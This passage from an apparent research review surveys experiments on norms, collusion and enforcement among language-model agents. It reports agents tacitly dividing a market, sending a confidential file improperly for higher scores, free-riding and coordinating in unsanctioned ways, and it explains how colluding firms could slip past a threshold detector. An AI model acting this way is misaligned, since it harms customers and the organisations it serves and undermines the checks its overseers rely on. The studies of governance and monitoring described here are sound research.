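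The mechanisms that support good norms also support harmful ones. Axelrod's main example of a metanorm comes from a lynching in Texas in 1930. A mob had set fire to a courthouse with a black prisoner inside, and when a bystander called it a shame, somebody broke several of his teeth with a bottle. Such punishment presumably kept most people from objecting.

Axelrod also simulated two groups of unequal power. One had 20 members, who lost 3 points when punished, and the other had 10 members, who lost 9. Without metanorms, both groups defected freely. With them, the stronger group could restrain the weaker one more easily than the other way round. He concluded that norms are easier to start when they serve the powerful few, and that many norms that almost everyone obeys do serve them. Total violations might well fall in a society whose norms serve the powerful, so researchers have to report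 each group's violations and gains separately.

Finally, a norm can outlive its purpose. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on old examples, such as children's stories from 20 years ago, may keep following norms that people have abandoned. Their violation rate would stay low even after the norm became useless, so a designer should repeat the comparison without the norm whenever circumstances change.

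## Testing for social order among agents built on language models

The agents in those simulations followed programmed strategies or learned from rewards. An agent built on a language model can also read a rule, and its training probably included many similar ones. The easiest way to govern it is therefore to write the rule into its prompt and hope that it complies. Two experiments from 2026 compared written rules with enforcement by other software. The written rule made hardly any difference in one experiment and worked perfectly in the other.

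### A market that two firms can divide

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms sell two products. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. In every round, each firm can make up to 100 units across both products. The price of each product is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the two firms make.

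If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,440 a round. If each firm instead makes only the product that costs it less, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800, while customers pay more and get less. In earlier work by Lin and others, firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market this way, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't exchange messages.

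Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated this with newer models. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, showed it up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and let it keep notes. They compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned:** The prompt contains no rules about competition.
- **Constitutional:** The prompt includes a notice that prohibits collusion, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. It also mentions possible monitoring, but a firm that ignores the notice suffers no penalty.
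- **Institutional:** A program monitors the market and can warn, fine or suspend a firm. Each firm's prompt shows its current status.

### The governance graph

The institutional regime is based on a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. The rules are separate from the program that applies them, as in the electronic institutions that run on AMELI.

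| State | Effect on the firm | How the firm can leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | It gets a warning if there is evidence of collusion |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires, or a fine follows if the problem persists |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | It returns to good standing by changing its behaviour, or faces suspension |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
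| Credited | A short period of restored standing | It becomes active again, or gets a new warning |

A detector uses fixed thresholds, rather than a language model, to check for four signs of collusion: firms changing output together, firms keeping their output unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A second program, the controller, then carries out any move the graph allows and records it in a log that nobody can edit.

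A fined firm can earn a credit by producing a more balanced mix for two rounds in a row. It can spend the credit to lower its fine by one level. The notice in the prompt lists the firm's penalties so far, the other firm's status and ways to recover, such as producing more of both products.

The fines are large compared with the gain from collusion. Dividing the market earns each firm about $356 more per round than competing, and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. By the same calculation as for late payments, that fine deters a self-interested firm if the chance of incurring it exceeds about 56%. At the highest fine rate, a 20% chance is enough.

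### What enforcement changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from tier 0, no evidence of collusion, to tier 4, severe collusion. The tier depends on how much the firms specialise and dominate products compared with competitive firms. In this market, a competitive firm's cheaper product makes up about 64% of its output. If that share rises above about 84%, the run counts as severe collusion.

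Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played against themselves and each other. The six pairings had 15 runs each, for a total of 90 per regime:

| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini only | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
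| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast only | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The institution reduced collusion in all six pairings, by far more than chance would explain.

The threat of fines alone was not enough. Over the 90 runs, the controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Only nine runs needed no enforcement. The controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough without a break.

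It is less certain that customers benefited. The detector and the tiers rely on the same statistics, and the notices advised firms to diversify, which directly lowers their tier. Firms could also raise prices without changing their tier. If both firms cut their output of both products by a fifth, prices would rise from about $63 to $71 and each firm would earn about 10% more, but their specialisation and market shares would stay the same. The detector might flag the cut, because it checks whether firms change output in step.

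Profits offer some indirect evidence. The firms' combined profit fell from about $79,800 per run without governance to $66,800 under the institution, but part of the drop comes from the fines. The paper's figure for excess profit doesn't help, because it appears to be the profit from a whole run divided by the competitive profit from a single round.

The comparison also does not show which part of the institution worked. Its notices gave firms regular feedback that the constitutional prompt lacked, and no regime combined the notices with a fine of zero. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tried several versions of the institution before settling on one, but describe only one fixed text for the prohibition.

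### Rules for passing on a confidential file

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first results from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. In its main experiment, an agent working for one organisation, Alpha, has a confidential file and needs a specialist to process it. Alpha has its own specialist in some scenarios, but a specialist at another organisation, Beta, is often more attractive. The agent may send the file to Beta only with approval or after an authorised removal of the confidential content.

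Using Beta's specialist earns 10 points, or 9 with approval. Keeping the work inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the scenario, so the temptation varies. The agent can take at most six actions. Four models each went through 96 scenarios, which makes 384 episodes for each set of rules:

| Rules and checks | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
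| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule and a record of the original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Check that relied on alterable records | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Check tied to the original authority | 0 | 95.6% |

The agents in the first row had not been told about the restriction, so their 46 violations show how often they would do the forbidden thing for a better result, not how often they disobeyed. They did it in 20.8% of episodes when the internal option was worth only 2 points, and never when it was worth 10.

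The detailed rule and the successful check both prevented every violation. Agents with the detailed rule never tried to send the file improperly, while agents facing the check tried in 51 episodes and the check stopped them every time. These agents kept control of the task after a refusal, and in 44 of the 51 episodes they then completed it properly. A purchasing system could enforce N2 the same way, by rejecting an order and letting the buyer agent propose a smaller one.

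The other check, though written in ordinary code, failed because it relied on records that could change during the work, so its decisions could differ from what the file's owner had authorised. All 22 violations occurred in scenarios included to expose this weakness. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them and Mistral Small 4 committed the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none.

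Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, an organisation making 10,000 such decisions a year could have about 100 violations. If it relied on a written rule alone, nothing would stop these violations, and perhaps nobody would notice them.

The detailed rule could also lower agents' scores, because it required them to use an internal specialist whenever one was available, even if asking for approval would have earned more. Agents following it scored 6.2 points on average, compared with 6.8 under the successful check and 7.5 without rules. These scores include deductions that the researcher chose for delays and refusals, so the exact differences don't mean much.

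Only one agent makes decisions here, so the experiment tests compliance rather than order in a group. Bădică and colleagues relay a warning that many systems described as multi-agent lack real autonomy and social interaction.

In a smaller POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system capped each request at 30. Agents that needed less than 30 almost never asked for exactly 30 when they didn't know the cap. When they knew it, they did so in 7 of 256 decisions if their goal was their own benefit, and in 16 of 256 if their goal was everybody's benefit. An instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to zero. The effect is small, but a published limit such as the €10,000 in N2 could similarly become a target.

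### Why the written rule worked in only one study

The incentives to break the rule differ. An agent with a confidential file gives up only one point out of ten by asking for approval. A firm that competes instead of dividing the market gives up about a fifth of its profit in every round, and it can see from its records which strategy earned more. The constitutional notice contains both an instruction for each firm to maximise its profit and a ban on the most profitable arrangement.

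The length of the task may also matter. The file episodes end after at most six actions, while the market runs for dozens of rounds. A firm that writes "specialise in product A" in its notes will reread that advice in later rounds, and the advice may come to influence the firm more than the notice does.

The rules also differ in clarity. An agent either sends a file to Beta or doesn't, and the detailed rule specified what to do instead of sending it. Specialisation is a matter of degree, since even a competitive firm makes more of its cheaper product, and the notice didn't specify how much more was too much.

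Results from ContractSim suggest that the clarity of a rule may be important. The models there were also trying to maximise their gains over many rounds, but they broke far fewer contracts when the prompt forbade them to be the first to break one. It is much easier to determine whether a firm has paid what it owes than whether it specialises too much.

Finally, the two studies had no model in common. Neither isolates the cause of its own result or of the difference between the two results. Abdullah X acknowledges that the detailed rule and the failed check gave agents different information, so the results can't show whether text or code works better in general. A more informative experiment would put the same models in the market with a precise rule, such as "make no more than 70% of your output in one product", and add the notices and the fines separately.

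Until somebody runs it, the hospital has a good reason to put N2 in both the prompt and the ordering system. The rule in the prompt may prevent most attempts to break it, which saves time, and the system's check catches the rest.

A check outside the model can also stay the same when the model changes. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement, where a central record accepts or rejects every action the inhabitants attempt. The researchers disabled parts of the inhabitants' reasoning, reset their memories in the middle of tasks, and replaced the original programs with a language model, deepseek-v4-flash. The record still rejected invalid actions and never accepted the same piece of work twice.

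However, the settlement functioned less well when its inhabitants trusted a false report, because they wasted about 900 actions per run on it. The record blocked all 5,455 of these attempts but could not redirect the inhabitants to useful work. The experiment also didn't include an agent looking for a way around the record, which would be a harder test.

### Conventions that nobody wrote

Language models can also establish a common rule without a legislator, as the simulated drivers did when they settled on one side of the road. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two agents chose one of ten letters each. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered their last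 five interactions but didn't know that they belonged to a group.

With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, at about the same speed.

All the letters are equally good, so each should win equally often, but some won much more often than others. Individual agents' bias towards certain letters explains some of this. When "A" was available, for instance, most agents chose it from the start. But groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents had shown no bias in their first choice.

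Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in games with only two letters. Agents nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared by the third interaction, once agents had memories of both success and failure. In one case, an agent repeated a letter 85% of the time after a certain sequence of results, but only 45% after the same sequence with the letters swapped. Differences like this add up as agents learn from each other.

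Testing agents one at a time would therefore miss some biases of the group. Such a bias is harmless in a naming game, but it would matter more if purchasing agents settled on a common delivery time or payment period that suited large hospitals and not small ones.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter from the established one. When there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. It took a larger minority to displace a letter that groups tended to favour. A company that ran many agents in a market could perhaps shift a convention in its own favour this way, without breaking any explicit norm.

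Social order may also be emerging in open networks. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 770,000 registered accounts, about 12% of them active. The research found specialised roles and emerging norms, but agents that tried to cooperate on a task succeeded only 6.7% of the time. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported a case of unwanted order, in which agents had coordinated in unsanctioned ways.

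### A fishery with laws that the agents write

A convention is easy to follow because everybody gains by conforming, but sharing a limited resource is harder because each agent gains by taking more. The standard test of this for language models is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Several agents share a resource such as a fishery for up to 12 months. Each month they decide how much to take and then talk. Whatever remains can grow back, but the resource collapses if they take too much.

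Few of the models in the original study preserved the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which extends the test to agents with unequal power, attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. One way to help agents with that reasoning, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), is to remind them how much everyone can take before the resource shrinks.

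In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the agents can propose laws after each harvest. Each law is a short computer program that might, for example, limit catches, tax members or expel somebody. Other software tests the program and shows the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approves the law, it applies from then on.

Five agents need seven fish each per round, or 35 in total. After each harvest, the remaining fish double in number, up to the capacity of the lake. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 per round forever. In the harshest version, the capacity gradually falls to 56, which allows a catch of only 28. Rehm ran each version 40 times, with eight models and five runs per model:

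| Conditions | Nobody starved in 12 rounds, without laws | Nobody starved in 12 rounds, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough fish | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish | 0.0% | 2.5% |

There is weak evidence that laws helped when fish were plentiful. The difference would be significant if it were the only one tested, but not after correcting for the study's six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made no clear difference.

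Rehm then gave the groups with too few fish a shared treasury of 100 units. A sustainable catch is seven units a round less than a group needs, so the treasury could have covered the shortfall for all 12 rounds. The share of groups that succeeded rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Most groups still failed, because they had to both agree on how to distribute the treasury and stop overfishing.

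Letting the models reason at greater length also raised success to 27.5%, the same rate as with the treasury, but all 11 successful groups expelled members. Rehm's main measure counts these groups as successes because nobody starved. By most standards of fairness, though, the treasury supported a far better social order.

The agents proposed many expulsions but rarely approved them. Rehm tested why by showing agents the same law in different forms. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member the law would immediately remove, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview showed no victim. Letting agents read the full program didn't close the gap.

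A hospital board that votes on rules drafted by software could make the same mistake. The preview should show whom a rule would affect in an emergency as well as on the day of the vote.

Larger groups of agents may do worse than small ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared resources. When successful strategies spread from agent to agent, large groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three games, while groups of four sometimes kept cooperating. Results from five agents sharing a lake may therefore overestimate how well hundreds would cooperate in a market.

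### Contracts that change the payoffs

The fishery's laws depended on a vote, but agents can also make agreements that give each of them a selfish reason to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four arrangements that make cooperation rational in theory. In the first, agents play repeatedly with the same partner. In the second, they change partners but can see each new partner's history. In the third, they can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. In the fourth, they can sign a contract that attaches payments to certain actions.

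The prisoner's dilemma shows how such a contract works. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players agree that a defector must give the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 2 points, more than the 1 it would get by defecting too, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

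Without an arrangement such as contracts, mediators or repeated interaction, all six models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators were the most effective. Repeated interaction worked much less well when partners changed, as they normally do in an open market.

This is encouraging for norms that take the form of commitments, but the game guarantees the payments. In ContractSim, where nobody enforced the contracts, models often broke them. The hospital and the seller would need a substitute for the game's rules, such as a deposit or a court.

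### Recognising a norm and its enforcement

An agent that is supposed to follow or enforce norms first has to recognise when they apply. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five models on this, using 30 short stories about five everyday norms, such as not littering and keeping one's place in a queue, and comic-strip versions of the same stories. The models answered eight questions about each version, including what the norm was, whether anyone had violated it and whether anyone had scolded the offender.

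On average, the models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for the written stories and 83.58% for the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%. It had also written the stories and drawn the comics, which could have given it an advantage, but it still came first in a small test with images from another model.

The hardest stories involved metanorms, with a median score of 75%, compared with about 96% for simple violations. Axelrod's remedy for weak enforcement would depend on agents being able to tell who had ignored an offence. An agent that couldn't might punish the wrong bystander.

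Even a perfect score would not show that a model obeys norms. The firms in the Cournot market divided the market despite being shown a written prohibition. Everyday norms are also easier to interpret than the hospital's. Almost everybody agrees on what littering is, but deciding whether a carrier counts as a third party under N4 takes some knowledge of the contract.

### How the tested models compare with those of late 2026

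None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The work on conventions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all several generations old. The test of norm reasoning included Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, which did best but is also old. The Cournot firms ran on small, fast models from 2025. Rehm's models were among the most recent, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5, but most were small too.

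Newer studies don't always use newer models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), a GovSim study, still used GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Cost only partly explains this. The model responses for all 5,280 POLIS episodes cost about $3, so even a model 100 times as expensive would have been affordable.

More capable models would probably recognise norms more reliably and plan better for a shrinking lake, but it is doubtful that they would cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason became free-riders in games where players contribute to a common fund. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by coordinating. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, both large and small models defected, with or without extended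 reasoning.

An agent that reasons better can foresee that overfishing will ruin everybody, but also that withholding a final payment will save money. Models of similar strength can also behave very differently, as the 18 violations by DeepSeek V3.2 show. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model behind its buyer agent. It can't do this for the seller's agent, whose model may change without notice, so its checks on the seller shouldn't depend on how an earlier model behaved.
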